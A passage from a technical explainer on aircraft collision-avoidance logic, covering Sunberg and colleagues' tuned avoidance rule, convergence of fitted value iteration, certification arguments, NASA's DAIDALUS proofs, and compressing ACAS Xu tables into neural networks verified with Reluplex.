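Sunberg and colleagues used two smaller grids instead of one six-dimensional grid. The first describes the intruder relative to the ownship with three variables: the distance between the aircraft, the bearing from the intruder to the ownship, and the difference between their headings. The second describes the ownship relative to the goal with two variables, the distance to the goal and the size of the angle between the ownship's heading and the direction to the goal. This angle ignores left and right because, without an intruder, a goal 30 degrees to the left is worth the same as one 30 degrees to the right.

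The last four features are an indicator for an NMAC, an indicator for being at the goal, the distance to the goal, and a constant. That leaves 1,809 points for the two grids. This total would fit a 12 × 12 × 12 intruder grid and a 9 × 9 goal grid, but the conference version by Sunberg and colleagues confirms only the twelve headings at each intruder position.

Without a goal, the three relative variables would be enough, because moving or rotating both aircraft together would change nothing. The goal is a fixed place on the map, so the full state needs six variables. Splitting the features treats the value as the sum of a term that depends on the intruder and one that depends on the goal.

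The split fails when the two groups interact. An intruder half a minute away is a threat to an ownship far from its goal but irrelevant to one about to arrive, because the encounter will end before the intruder reaches it. The example below uses invented values and reduces each group to two cases. Its last column is the least-squares fit of the form "intruder part plus goal part".

| Ownship | Intruder | Target value | Fitted value |
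|---|---|---|---|
| Far from goal | No threat | 70 | 45 |
| Far from goal | On a collision course | −30 | −5 |
| Near goal | No threat | 100 | 125 |
| Near goal | On a collision course | 100 | 75 |

The fit has to assign the same penalty for the intruder in both places, and the resulting value of 50 is too low far from the goal and too high near it. The intruder features therefore average over all the places where the ownship might be. These errors matter less than their size suggests, because the policy only compares positions that the ownship can reach within one step, and an error common to all of them does not change the choice.

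None of the features, including grid, depends on *dev* either, so the fitted value is the same before and after the first deviation.

The NMAC indicator is useful because the value function drops abruptly, by λ or more, at 152.4 m. A piecewise-linear function fitted to such a drop by least squares tends to overshoot on both sides, which is called the Gibbs phenomenon. Sunberg and colleagues reduced the overshoot by moving each sampled state within the grids to the nearest grid point before computing its target.

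Overlap among the features can also cause problems in the fitting software. Inside each grid, the interpolation weights sum to 1, the same value as the constant feature. If all the samples lie inside both grids, infinitely many sets of feature weights produce the same fitted values, and the matrix inverse in the textbook least-squares formula doesn't exist. A program should compute the Moore–Penrose pseudo-inverse, which the conference version names, without forming that inverse. Of the equivalent sets of feature weights, the pseudo-inverse gives the one with the smallest Euclidean norm.

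Plots of the value function and policy look reasonable. For an ownship pointing north and an intruder flying south-east, the value is low in front of the intruder and to its south, and high near the goal. Over most of the map, every D leads to the same value and the policy uses the smallest, 152.4 m. It uses larger distances in front of the intruder and to its south. A band of small D crosses the middle of that region, where every D again leads to the same value. Limited turning could explain this, as in the example above, where three values of D had the same effect over the next second.

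### Choosing D in flight without random numbers

The ownship could in principle use V directly to choose D, but it would have to average over the intruder's possible turns at each step. Sunberg and colleagues move this averaging to the ground with a second function, defined over post-decision states. A post-decision state q combines the ownship's position and heading after the next step with the intruder's position and heading before it. In other words, the ownship has carried out its decision but the intruder has not yet moved. Its value is

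V_q(q) = average over w of V(h(q, w))

where h moves the intruder by one step with random turn rate w. After the 35 rounds, the computer samples 50,000 post-decision states, estimates this average for each from 20 draws, and fits a second list of 1,813 weights to the results.

In flight, for each of the five values of D, the ownship runs the TRL, computes where the resulting turn would bring it after one step, and looks up V_q for that position with the intruder at its current position. It then uses the D with the highest V_q, or the smallest such D if several tie. With ordinary interpolation, at most 16 of the 1,813 features are nonzero in any state, so each look-up is a short sum. At 8 bytes each, the weights take up about 14.5 kB, compared with 276 MB for the vertical table of the ACAS X prototype, though the weights cover a much simpler problem with fixed speeds and no altitude.

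Tsitsiklis and Van Roy (1996), in *Feature-Based Methods for Large Scale Dynamic Programming*, used the same idea to play Tetris. Their program assigns a value to the wall of bricks after it places the current piece and before the next one appears. The result of placing a piece is certain and the next piece is random, so the features only need to describe the wall.

The approach also helps in collision avoidance because the TRL is discontinuous. In the worked example with D = 228.6 m, the rule returns a 40-degree left turn if the intruder is moved to (900, 50) and a 40-degree right turn if it is moved to (900, −50). A conventional alternative fits a function Q(s, D), the value of using distance D in state s. A grid for Q would interpolate between these two cases and assign an intruder straight ahead a blend of the values of turning left and turning right. With post-decision states, the ownship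 runs the actual rule at its actual position and interpolates only the value of the resulting position, which changes fairly smoothly except at the edge of the NMAC zone.

Using post-decision states during the 35 rounds would slow them down. Each sampled q would lead to 20 next states, and the computer would have to run the rule for all five values of D in each one, which would take 100 ownship simulations instead of five. Sunberg and colleagues therefore used the ordinary value function for the rounds and converted it at the end.

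Sunberg and colleagues decided against computing D during the flight with Monte Carlo tree search, the same algorithm that was used to find failures in ACAS X. The search simulates many possible continuations from the present state, so it needs no fitted value function. But it requires considerable computing power on board, and they expected its reliance on pseudorandom numbers to make certification slow and difficult. A fixed seed would make the search repeatable, but the chosen D would still depend on an arbitrary seed, and a tester could not work out the correct answer without repeating the whole search. By contrast, the look-up is a fixed sequence of arithmetic operations, which a developer can specify and test in line with DO-178C.

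The published formula for choosing D in flight compares only V_q and leaves out the immediate reward. Sunberg and colleagues justify this by saying that V_q equals Q when both are exact, but with their definitions Q also includes R(s, D). The omission makes no difference after the first deviation, when R is the same for every D, but before then R includes the penalty of 100 for any choice that starts a turn. In the numerical example above, the backup preferred to continue straight ahead (−41 against −56), while a comparison of next-state values alone would choose the hard left turn (45 against −40). The penalty still has some influence, because it lowers the fitted value of positions from which a deviation is likely. Adding R(s, D) in flight would be easy and need no random numbers, so anyone rebuilding the method should check how the published code treats it.

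### Does the fitting converge?

Value iteration with a full table always converges on a discounted problem, because each backup shrinks the largest error in the table by at least the discount factor γ, a number slightly below 1 that multiplies each future reward. Fitting can prevent convergence if it enlarges errors by more than the backup reduces them.

Sunberg and colleagues first tried a small number of global features, such as distance, heading and trigonometric functions of these, which would have been more compact than a grid. The computation failed to converge, so they "resorted to using a grid".

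Tsitsiklis and Van Roy's smallest example of divergence has two states and one weight. The first state always leads to the second, which leads only to itself, and all rewards are zero. The correct values are therefore zero. The single feature is 1 in the first state and 2 in the second, so the estimated values are w and 2w, and w = 0 would represent the answer perfectly. Suppose that the current estimate is some other w. The backup gives both states the target 2γw, because both lead to the second state. The new weight w′ minimizes

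(w′ − 2γw)² + (2w′ − 2γw)²

and the solution is w′ = (6/5)·γ·w. If γ is above 5/6, the weight grows at every round. Without a discount it grows by 20% each time, and after 35 rounds it is about 590 times its original size. The cause is that one weight controls both states. Raising the first state's value towards its target also raises the second's, which then raises the next target. A global feature such as distance has the same weakness, since a change to its weight alters the value of every state at once.

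Interpolation avoids this. Gordon's *Stable Function Approximation in Dynamic Programming* (1995) proved convergence for a wide class of methods, including those that estimate a state's value from its nearest neighbours. These methods are now called averagers, because every fitted value is a weighted average of target values, with no negative weights. Such an average cannot lie outside the range of the numbers averaged, so the fit never enlarges the largest error. Gordon also showed that an approximate algorithm for one problem can be an exact algorithm for another. For a grid, the other problem has an aircraft that lands between grid points jump at random to one of the surrounding points, as in the ACAS X computation. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy proved a similar result for interpolation between selected states in discounted problems with finitely many states.

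Neither guarantee covers the feature set of Sunberg and colleagues, even though most of its features are interpolation weights. The intruder grid would qualify on its own. If the samples were moved to the grid points, least squares would assign each point the average of its targets. Adding the goal grid changes this, as the four-row example shows. The highest target there was 100, so no average of the targets could exceed 100, but the fitted value for an ownship near the goal with no threat was 125. The next round would use 125 as that state's value when computing new targets.

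In that example, each fitted value is ¾ of its own target, plus ¼ of each target that shares its row or column in a two-by-two arrangement, minus ¼ of the opposite one. If every target is wrong by up to 10, the fitted value can be wrong by up to 15. With ten cases in each group instead of two, the factor rises from 1.5 to about 2.6. These are worst cases, in which all the errors have the least favourable signs, and they don't show that the 2016 computation diverged. But they do mean that the argument that averagers converge doesn't apply here. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy's theorem also requires features that do not duplicate one another. The constant duplicates each grid, but dropping the surplus features would solve that.

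A different kind of guarantee depends on how the computer samples states. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy (1997), in *Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning*, showed that a related method, which learns a value function from simulated transitions, converges with any linear features if it samples states as often as the system visits them. It can diverge when the sampling ignores the system's dynamics. Sunberg and colleagues sampled uniformly, which puts many samples in states that real encounters would rarely reach. Their computation also chooses the best action at each step, while the 1997 result concerns a system without choices.

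How states are sampled can affect the quality of the policy even when convergence is guaranteed. In Tsitsiklis and Van Roy's Tetris experiment, the program cleared an average of 32 rows per game when it learned from walls produced by a reasonable player, and 11 when it learned from randomly generated walls.

The reward in the 2016 method has no discount either, which weakens the theory further. Course slides from Brown University (2024) give a standard bound for averagers. If each round of fitting introduces an error of at most e, the total error is at most e ÷ (1 − γ). This is 100e at γ = 0.99 and infinite without a discount. Stopping after 35 rounds gives a finite bound of 35e, because each round adds at most e to the previous error. The 35e bound applies to any fitting method, including the two-grid one, but e may grow from round to round for features that can exaggerate. Sunberg and colleagues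 do not report the fitting errors needed to estimate e.

They also stopped after a fixed number of rounds and stated no test of convergence. Their evaluation of the policy in simulated encounters is indirect evidence that the values were usable, since badly diverging weights would probably have produced a poor policy. Anyone repeating the computation for another aircraft could check more directly by recording the fitted values at a fixed set of states after every round. These values should settle, apart from small fluctuations that continue because each round draws new samples.

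Other methods have firmer guarantees. Lizotte (2011), in *Convergent Fitted Value Iteration with Linear Function Approximation*, restricts the least-squares fit so that it cannot enlarge the largest error, and proves that this permits more kinds of approximation than averagers do. *Limiting Extrapolation in Linear Approximate Value Iteration* (2020) describes an algorithm that combines values estimated at selected anchor states, to limit how much errors grow while keeping the compactness of linear features. Either might suit the two-grid feature set. Using the intruder grid alone would be the simplest option with a guarantee, but its values could not reflect where the goal is, so the optimizer could not weigh a safer heading against a longer flight.

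## What the tuned rule gains, and whether it stays trusted

The case for the 2016 method is that tuning D makes a hand-written rule perform better and leaves it as trustworthy as before. Simulation supports the claim about performance, within fairly narrow limits. The claim about trust is true of each separate decision but not necessarily of a whole flight, because a single change of D at a bad moment can cause an NMAC that would not have happened if D had stayed at either value.

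### Three controllers on the same encounters

Sunberg and colleagues compared three controllers: the rule with a fixed D, the tuned rule, and a controller with no rule, in which dynamic programming directly chooses one of five turn rates (full or half rate to either side, or straight ahead). The third controller uses the same features and reward as the tuned rule, but 50,000 sampled states per round instead of 10,000.

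Every encounter starts with the ownship at (0, 0), flying north towards a goal 1,000 m away. The intruder starts 800 to 1,500 m from the point (500, 500), on a heading within 135 degrees of the direction to that point. All three controllers faced the same random intruder turns, so none had easier encounters than the others.

The experiment used two sets of 10,000 encounters. The researchers used the first set to count how often each controller left its course. In 1,009 of those encounters, the ownship would have an NMAC if it held its course. For the second set, they kept only encounters that would end in an NMAC without avoidance, and estimated each controller's risk ratio as the fraction that still ended in an NMAC when it was used. This selection makes the estimate much more precise, because a controller with a risk ratio of 5% has about 500 NMACs in the second set but would have only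 about 50 among the 1,009 dangerous encounters in the first.

Each controller ran at several settings, which gave a curve of risk against deviations. The last column compares the curves at a risk ratio of 5%, with deviations scaled so that the directly optimized controller scores 100.

| Controller | Settings tested | Deviations at a risk ratio of 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Rule with fixed D | D = 250, 300, 350, 400 and 500 m | 131 |
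| Tuned rule | Six NMAC penalties λ, from 100 to 31,600 | 118 |
| Direct optimization | Five NMAC penalties λ, from 300 to 1,500 | 100 |

The fixed rule deviates 31% more often than direct optimization and the tuned rule 18% more often, so tuning reduces deviations by about 10%. Sunberg and colleagues call the excess over direct optimization the "price of trust", and tuning removes about two-fifths of it.

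### How firm the figures are

The standard error of the 5% is √(0.05 × 0.95 ÷ 10,000), or 0.22 percentage points, so the true value probably lies between 4.6% and 5.4%. The deviation counts are also fairly precise. Sunberg and colleagues' published figure covers 2,500 to 5,500 deviations per 10,000 encounters. A count of 3,500 has a standard error of about 48, and a 10% difference is about seven times that, so chance is not a plausible explanation. Reading the curves at exactly 5% adds some error because it requires interpolating between a few tested settings.

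A more serious problem is that the second set leaves out NMACs induced by the ownship's manoeuvres, which a risk ratio normally includes. The first set contains 8,991 encounters that would end safely if the ownship held its course. If a controller caused an NMAC in one in 200 of these, that would add 45 NMACs to the 50 or so it failed to prevent, raising the risk ratio from 5% to about 9.5%. The researchers could have counted induced NMACs in the first set, but they report only deviations for that set.

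Even the best controller turns more often than it needs to. If a controller deviates 2,500 times and only 1,009 encounters are dangerous, at least about 60% of its deviations are unnecessary in hindsight. Many of these are unavoidable, because the ownship has to decide before it knows where the intruder will turn.

Keeping the rule accounts for only part of the 18%. Both optimized controllers rely on fitted value functions, and a better fit could improve either. The published formula for choosing D in flight also omits the immediate penalty for a first turn, so the tuned rule may deviate more often than necessary.

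The measure also favours the optimized controllers. Their reward penalizes a first deviation and ignores its size, which is how the experiment counts deviations, whereas the fixed rule always searches for the heading closest to the goal. After the first turn, the reward does little to keep a detour short. Figures for the extra distance flown would show whether the optimized controllers deviate less often but take longer detours. It would also have been useful to test a fourth controller with a simple hand-written schedule for D, such as one based on range. Without it, the experiment can't show how much of the 10% requires dynamic programming.

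### What the simulation leaves out

The ownship in the experiment knows the intruder's position and heading exactly. Measurement errors would matter in practice because the rule is discontinuous. In the earlier example, the intruder was 900 m ahead, and moving it 100 m sideways reversed the turn. A typical bearing error of 10 degrees would misplace it by about 160 m at that range. Sunberg and colleagues suggest handling sensor noise with Monte Carlo value iteration, a method for partially observable problems, while keeping the rule between the optimizer and the aircraft.

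The only intruder never reacts. If it carried the same controller, the two aircraft could turn into each other, and the rule has no messages for coordinating them. Both aircraft fly level at constant speed, so the results do not cover an intruder that climbs, descends or slows down.

The test used the same model of the intruder's turns as the optimization. In this model, turns in successive seconds are independent, whereas real aircraft usually hold a turn for some time. An intruder that turns steadily at 3 degrees per second changes heading by 30 degrees in 10 seconds, which is not unusual in the model. But at every moment the policy predicts that the intruder will, on average, fly straight from then on, so it keeps predicting the wrong path. Sunberg and colleagues expect good performance under other models because earlier research found that optimized avoidance logic tolerates modelling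 errors. That research did not involve a tuned rule, so this still needs testing.

### The argument for inherited trust

Sunberg and colleagues acknowledge that regulators are "sometimes rightly" wary of directly optimized systems. They argue that once an authority has approved the rule for every D in some range, the tuned version deserves the same trust and should be easier to certify. The argument has two premises: the rule is acceptable at every D in the range, and the tuned controller always does what the rule would do at some D in that range.

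If the argument worked, an authority would not need to check the optimizer's 1,813 weights for safety, because no value of D the weights could produce would be dangerous. A bad set of weights would only cause needless turns. This would avoid the main difficulty with the ACAS X table.

The second premise is true by construction. The first is doubtful for the range used in the experiment, because the lowest value, 152.4 m, equals the NMAC radius. With D fixed there, the rule allows a path just outside the NMAC zone, which leaves no margin if the intruder turns. The researchers tested fixed values only between 250 and 500 m, and an authority would probably not accept 152.4 m as a permanent setting. The researchers could raise the minimum to 250 m, but the tuned rule could then no longer hold its course when the predicted miss distance is between 152 and 250 m, and some of the 10% gain probably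 depends on doing so.

Even if both premises hold, the conclusion doesn't follow. The approvals at D = 152.4 m and D = 228.6 m each apply to flights on which D keeps that value throughout, so neither covers the path of a controller that changes D from one value to the other.

### A change of D that causes an NMAC

Suppose that the ownship is at (0, 0), flying north at 30 m/s, and the intruder is at (600, −1400), flying east at 60 m/s. If the ownship holds its course, it will cross in front of the intruder and they will come within 89 m of each other, which is an NMAC. The rule predicts these miss distances for headings 10 degrees apart:

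| Heading | −50° | −40° | −30° | −20° | −10° | 0° | +10° | +20° | +30° | +40° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miss distance (m) | 268 | 187 | 109 | 36 | 31 | 89 | 136 | 168 | 180 | 166 |

Changing D from 152.4 m to 228.6 m, the next value on the optimizer's list, reverses the turn from right to left. With D = 152.4 m, the rule returns +20 degrees, a slight right turn that lets the ownship cross further in front of the intruder. With D = 228.6 m, crossing in front is not enough, because no right turn of less than 80 degrees gives more than 180 m, so the rule returns −50 degrees and the ownship passes behind the intruder.

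The consequences depend on when the change happens. The next table shows the encounter second by second. It assumes the ownship turns at its maximum rate of 18.7 degrees per second, the intruder never turns, and the goal is so far north that its direction never changes.

| Value of D | What the ownship does | Closest approach |
|---|---|---|
| 152.4 m throughout | Turns right and crosses in front | 153 m |
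| 228.6 m throughout | Turns left and passes behind | 232 m |
| 152.4 m, then 228.6 m after 8 s | Turns right, then left, and passes behind | about 230 m |
| 152.4 m, then 228.6 m after 10 s | Turns right, then left, then changes direction three more times | NMAC after 24 s |

In the last case, the ownship has flown to the right for 10 seconds when D increases. It now needs to turn to a heading of about 80 or 90 degrees on either side, and the left is slightly closer to the goal. It turns left, but three seconds later the right is slightly closer. The rule recalculates every second and doesn't favor the turn already in progress, so it switches sides again at 14 and 15 seconds. By the time it settles on a right turn, too little time remains.

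The intruder flew straight, and the only change was an increase in the requested separation. A fixed D of 228.6 m would also have failed from the position reached after 10 seconds, but an ownship that had used 228.6 m from the start would never have reached it. Tests of each fixed value of D would miss the failure unless they also started from positions reached using other values.

This encounter is not from the 2016 experiment, although its mirror image, with the intruder at (600, 1400) flying west, starts inside the region used there. The optimizer might well avoid such a change of D, because it learned from simulations that penalize NMACs. But safety would then depend on the fitted value function, and the argument for inherited trust was supposed to remove that dependence.

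### What still holds, and what could close the gap

The rule still gives some protection at every step. If any candidate heading has a predicted miss distance of at least D, the rule returns one that does, even if the optimizer's weights are faulty. Since D is never below 152.4 m, that heading has no predicted NMAC. Direct optimization lacks this protection, so a faulty value could turn the aircraft straight towards the intruder.

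Sunberg and colleagues describe the rule's trajectories as "guaranteed safe", which is too strong. The prediction assumes that the intruder flies straight and the ownship turns instantly, and sometimes no heading provides the required separation. In the last row of the table, the heading returned at every step from 10 to 18 seconds had a predicted miss distance of at least 228.6 m, but the aircraft still had an NMAC.

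The rule also makes decisions easier to explain. After an incident, an investigator could confirm that the ownship turned to −50 degrees because D was 228.6 m, but would still have to examine the fitted weights to explain that value of D.

One way to restore the argument is to certify the rule for arbitrary switching. This requires a set of states S that contains no NMAC and satisfies

if s is in S, then F(s, D, w) is in S for every allowed D and every allowed intruder turn w

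where F gives the next state. A flight that starts in S can then never leave it, whatever sequence of values the optimizer chooses. The example rules this out for the unmodified rule with the five published values of D, because no such set can include its starting state. The condition also needs a limit on how fast the intruder can turn. The normal distribution in the 2016 model has no limit, so with that model an authority could ask only for a low probability of an NMAC.

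A less demanding version gives each value of D its own safe set and allows D to change only to a value whose set contains the current state. The proof by Jeannin and colleagues takes a similar approach to ACAS X advisories. An onboard check would need these sets to be computed in advance and would resemble the run-time monitors used with learned policies.

Limits on how far or how often D may change would not have helped here, because D changed only once and by one step. A ban on reversing a turn would have helped, because the ownship would have stayed more than 228 m from the intruder if it had kept turning right after 10 seconds. But the ban would be dangerous if an intruder turned the same way and made a reversal necessary, as the Tu-154's descent did over Überlingen. Any limit also changes the problem that the optimizer solves, so the designer would need to include it in the MDP and measure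 the gain again.

The remaining option is to test the tuned controller as a whole, using large simulations and searches for rare failures like those used for ACAS X. This is feasible, and the 2016 experiment is a small example. But a directly optimized controller would need the same tests and would deviate less often. The reasons to accept the 18% difference would then be that the tuned controller has a lower limit on D and is easier to explain.

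### DAIDALUS, a real logic with adjustable parameters

NASA's DAIDALUS (Detect and Avoid Alerting Logic for Unmanned Systems) shows how much engineers can prove about hand-written logic with user-set parameters. According to NASA, Appendix G of DO-365, the minimum operational performance standards for detect-and-avoid systems on unmanned aircraft, includes DAIDALUS. It acts earlier in an encounter than a collision-avoidance system and helps a remote pilot stay "well clear" of other traffic, the unmanned equivalent of see and avoid.

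Muñoz, Narkawicz and colleagues, in *DAIDALUS* (2015), define a loss of well clear by distance and time. With the default thresholds, two aircraft have lost it when they are within 450 ft vertically and either

- the horizontal range r is at most 4,000 ft, or
- the predicted horizontal miss distance is at most 4,000 ft and τ_mod is between 0 and 35 seconds, where τ_mod = (r² − 4000²) ÷ (r × closing speed).

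The 4,000 ft threshold is eight times the NMAC radius and twice the largest D in the 2016 experiment. In the example above, the aircraft start 4,997 ft apart and τ_mod is 8 seconds. If they were at similar altitudes, DAIDALUS would treat them as too close before the tuned rule made its first turn.

For guidance, DAIDALUS divides the possible headings into bands that either keep the ownship well clear or do not. It simulates the ownship turning at a set rate, one degree at a time by default, and from each heading projects it straight ahead for the rest of the look-ahead time. It projects other aircraft along straight paths throughout. Unlike the 2016 rule, this calculation includes the time needed to turn. DAIDALUS produces similar bands for horizontal and vertical speed.

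### What is proved about DAIDALUS, and what users may change

NASA's researchers wrote the algorithms in the Prototype Verification System (PVS), a program that checks mathematical proofs. According to Muñoz and colleagues, one theorem shows that the software marks a heading step as a conflict exactly when turning to it would cause a loss of well clear within the look-ahead time. This holds for any thresholds, but only if the aircraft fly as projected.

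Other proofs concern the definition of "well clear". According to NASA slides, two aircraft always agree on whether they are well clear, and aircraft flying straight can lose well clear during at most one continuous interval. These requirements helped the responsible panel reject two of three proposed definitions. Dutle (2024) adds that smaller thresholds give volumes nested inside the larger ones, so alerts can only become more severe as the intruder approaches. If neither aircraft manoeuvres, an alert also lasts at least until the closest approach.

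The 2016 rule is also nested, since any heading that satisfies a large D also satisfies a smaller one. The recommended turn in the example still reversed, because raising D removed the slight right turns from the set and the closest remaining heading was on the other side. DAIDALUS can also recommend a single direction, which could reverse in the same way if someone raised its thresholds during an encounter.

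NASA's documentation lists many settings that users can change, including the look-ahead time, the ownship's turn rate and speed limits, the alert thresholds, and the minimum separation allowed while regaining well clear. It restricts some of these. For example, the minimum separation can't be smaller than the NMAC distance, a lower limit similar to the one on D. A program may change the settings at any time but normally sets them once, at the start. The 2016 rule has no equivalent of the optional persistence setting, which affects how the recommended direction changes over time.

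Version 2 makes changing thresholds during flight a standard feature. Narkawicz, Muñoz and Dutle, in *Sensor Uncertainty Mitigation and Dynamic Well Clear Volumes in DAIDALUS* (2018), describe an ownship that switches thresholds when it enters the airspace around an airport, or uses a smaller volume for slow, light intruders. The paper's theorems cover predictions under a given set of thresholds, and each prediction remains correct after a switch. But a property that extends over time may fail. If the thresholds shrink while an intruder is approaching, an alert can disappear before the closest approach, which the proof rules out only for fixed thresholds. The 2016 argument has the same gap. The consequences are milder because the software advises a pilot, and because a few understandable events trigger the switches instead of a fitted value function.

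### What proof leaves to testing

The proofs do not show which thresholds to use. Narkawicz and colleagues call choosing them an operational problem that requires examining how the algorithms behave with different values. The problem includes choosing bounds for sensor errors. One method guarantees that DAIDALUS will report any loss of well clear as long as the errors stay within those bounds and the aircraft fly straight.

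A second method uses a probability threshold p and assumes nothing about the shape of the error distribution. It allows for √(1/p − 1) standard deviations of error, which is 4.4 for p = 5%. If the errors were known to be normally distributed, 1.6 would give the same one-sided guarantee. Avoiding that assumption therefore requires a margin more than twice as wide, which causes more alerts.

The software in use is separate from the model in PVS. Muñoz and colleagues compared the two on 95 difficult encounters with about 180 time steps each, and the results differed on fewer than 0.1% of the steps. This is good evidence that the software matches the model, but not a proof. Ferreira, Moscato and colleagues, in *A provably correct floating-point implementation of Well Clear Avionics Concepts*, point out that the proofs assume exact arithmetic, whereas a computer rounds its numbers. A rounding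 error could change the result of a comparison and make the program take the wrong branch. They generated C code for the well-clear module directly from the formal model and proved limits on its rounding error. The code issues a warning whenever rounding might change a branch, though some of these warnings are false.

The proofs also do not give a risk ratio. They establish whether a manoeuvre would keep the aircraft well clear if everyone flew as projected, but the pilot may respond late and the intruder may turn. *Analyzing the Closed-Loop Performance of Detect-And-Avoid Systems* (2023) examines performance when the guidance and the aircraft's response affect each other, using a prototype of ACAS sXu. A designer who let an optimizer adjust DAIDALUS in flight would need closed-loop tests of this kind too, because every band could be correct for the thresholds in force at the time and the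 sequence of turns could still lead to an NMAC.

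## Replacing the table with neural networks, and checking them

The tuned rule of 2016 and DAIDALUS both keep hand-written logic on the aircraft. Researchers working on ACAS Xu, the version of ACAS X for larger unmanned aircraft, kept the optimized policy instead, but its table of turn advisories was too large for most avionics. They trained neural networks that take up a thousandth of the space and do about as well in simulation. It has proved much harder to show that such a network never gives a dangerous advisory than to train one. All the networks discussed here are research prototypes. The ACAS X logic that regulators have accepted is a table, and Katz and colleagues mention neural compression only as recent research.

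### Why the turn table strains avionics

*Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) describes a horizontal table with seven state variables and 120 million grid points. Each point has a score for each of five advisories: clear of conflict (no manoeuvre), a weak left or right turn at 1.5 degrees per second, and a strong left or right turn at 3 degrees per second. The table therefore holds 600 million scores, which take up 2.4 GB at 4 bytes each. Dynamic programming had produced a table 180 times larger, which the designers reduced to this size by removing grid points where the scores vary smoothly.

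A modern computer can easily hold the 2.4 GB table, but certifying new aircraft hardware is slow and expensive, so the designers wanted the logic to run on older units. These units have no formal storage limit, but Julian and colleagues considered anything under 120 MB, a twentieth of the table's size, small enough.

Simpler compression methods did not work well enough. Methods that exploit the table's symmetry lost too much performance before they saved enough space. Decision trees, which sort states by a series of yes-or-no questions, gave a different advisory from the table in more than 6% of states, even at 100 MB.

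### Training a network to copy the table

A neural network of this kind consists of layers of units. Each unit multiplies the outputs of the previous layer by fitted weights, sums the results, and adds a constant. If the total is positive, the unit outputs it, and otherwise it outputs zero. This rule is called a rectified linear unit, or ReLU. The first network that Julian and colleagues trained takes the seven state variables and returns the five scores. It has six hidden layers and about 600,000 weights, which occupy 2.4 MB.

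The usual way to train such a network is to minimize the squared difference between its scores and the table's. The network's scores are then accurate, but it often chooses the wrong advisory because the best two advisories have nearly equal scores in many states. Suppose the table scores a left turn at 10 and no manoeuvre at 11, where lower is better. A network that predicts 9 and 12 and one that predicts 11 and 10 both have a total squared error of 2, but only the first advises the left turn.

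Julian and colleagues therefore used an asymmetric loss, which multiplies the squared error by a factor when the network overestimates the cost of the best advisory or underestimates the cost of any other. There are four other advisories, so the factor for the best one is four times as large. With invented factors of 40 and 10, the loss in the example stays at 2 for the first network and rises to 50 for the second. In states where the table advises a turn, networks trained with the asymmetric loss preserved the advisory 90–94% of the time, compared with 72–74% for those trained with ordinary squared error.

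The single network took 50 times as long to evaluate as the table, which was too slow because ACAS Xu may have to handle 30 intruders, each with several possible states, within one second. Julian and colleagues divided the data by previous advisory (five values) and by τ, the time until loss of vertical separation (nine values), and trained a separate small network on each of the 45 combinations. Only one of these networks runs for a given state, which brought the time down to slightly less than the table's. Each network had six hidden layers of 45 units. Most later researchers have studied versions with 50 units per layer. These have 13,305 weights each, so all 45 together again take up about 2.4 MB.

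### What simulation showed

In 1.5 million simulated encounters, the single large network had an NMAC probability of 1.272 in 10,000, compared with 1.546 for the table. If every encounter counts equally, these figures correspond to about 191 and 232 NMACs. The difference is about two standard errors, which suggests but does not establish that the network has the lower NMAC probability.

The first version of the 45 small networks did worse than the table, and Julian and colleagues traced this to two features of the training data. One was a penalty that stops the system from ending an alert while the aircraft are still on course to pass within 4,000 ft of each other. This penalty makes the score for "clear of conflict" jump at the edge of a narrow band, and a network fits such jumps badly because it is a continuous function. The team removed the penalty from the training data and added it back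 to the network's output with ordinary code.

The other was the online costs, the adjustments that ACAS X makes to the scores just before choosing an advisory. The asymmetric loss widens the gap between the best advisory and the rest, so an online cost large enough to change the table's choice often failed to change the network's. The fix was to compute the best advisory with the online costs included and use it in the loss. The next table shows the effect of each change over 10 million encounters, using an updated score table.

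| System | NMACs per million encounters | Alert | Reversal | Alert interrupted by "clear of conflict" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score table | 147.2 | 67.1% | 2.7% | 9.7% |
| 45 networks, first version | 184.6 | 56.7% | 4.8% | 7.0% |
| Penalty removed from the training data | 156.4 | 61.0% | 4.4% | 7.5% |
| Online costs included as well | 145.1 | 65.1% | 3.1% | 8.0% |

The final networks are as safe as the table in this test. The difference between 147.2 and 145.1 is well within sampling error, but the increase in reversals is not. Julian and colleagues suggest that a network can outperform its training data because its output varies smoothly between grid points, while their table look-up used the nearest point. The table might therefore have performed better with interpolation.

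These averages can hide errors, because most states need no manoeuvre and are easy to copy. In *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026) compared five of the 45 networks with the ACAS Xu tables state by state. The networks matched 92–99% of the states where the table advises no manoeuvre, but only 57–70% of those where it advises a turn, which are the states where the advisory matters most. The match rate for turns is far below the 90–94% of the 2018 study. Part of the gap may come from a change of table, since their tables have about 449 million states, nearly four times as many as the 2018 table. Their count also treats a weak left turn in place of a strong one as the same kind of mismatch as a right turn in place of a left.

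### Turning a network into constraints

Simulation tests a network only on the states that happen to come up, out of the infinitely many it accepts. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) introduced a method that can prove a statement about every input in a region. The method searches for an input that violates the statement. Any input it finds is a concrete error to examine, and if it shows that none exists, the statement is proved.

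One of their ten ACAS Xu properties, the third, says that if the intruder is close, directly ahead and flying towards the ownship, the network will not advise clear of conflict. Let ρ be the distance in feet, θ the direction of the intruder relative to the ownship's heading, ψ the intruder's heading relative to the ownship's (both in radians), and v the speeds in feet per second. In these networks the lowest score y is the best. The property is then:

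if 1500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, ψ ≥ 3.10, v_own ≥ 980 and v_int ≥ 960,

then y_COC > min(y_WL, y_WR, y_SL, y_SR)

where COC is clear of conflict and the other labels are the weak and strong left and right turns. A violation would be an input that satisfies the first line while y_COC is less than or equal to each of the other four scores. All of these conditions are linear inequalities, which the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear problems, handles efficiently.

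The difficulty is the ReLU units, which are not linear. For each one, Reluplex uses two variables, b for the total before the rule applies and f for the output. One of two cases must hold:

- active: b ≥ 0 and f = b
- inactive: b ≤ 0 and f = 0

Each case is linear, so fixing a case for every unit leaves a linear problem. But an ACAS Xu network has 300 units, which gives 2³⁰⁰ (about 2 × 10⁹⁰) combinations of cases. Katz, Barrett and colleagues proved that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every instance quickly.

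Reluplex avoids most of these combinations by delaying the choice. It lets f and b be temporarily inconsistent, repairs one of them, and chooses a case only after five repairs to the same unit have failed. It also keeps updating upper and lower bounds for every variable. If the lower bound on b is positive, the unit must be active and needs no choice. Katz, Barrett and colleagues often found that choosing a case for about 10% of the units determined the rest.

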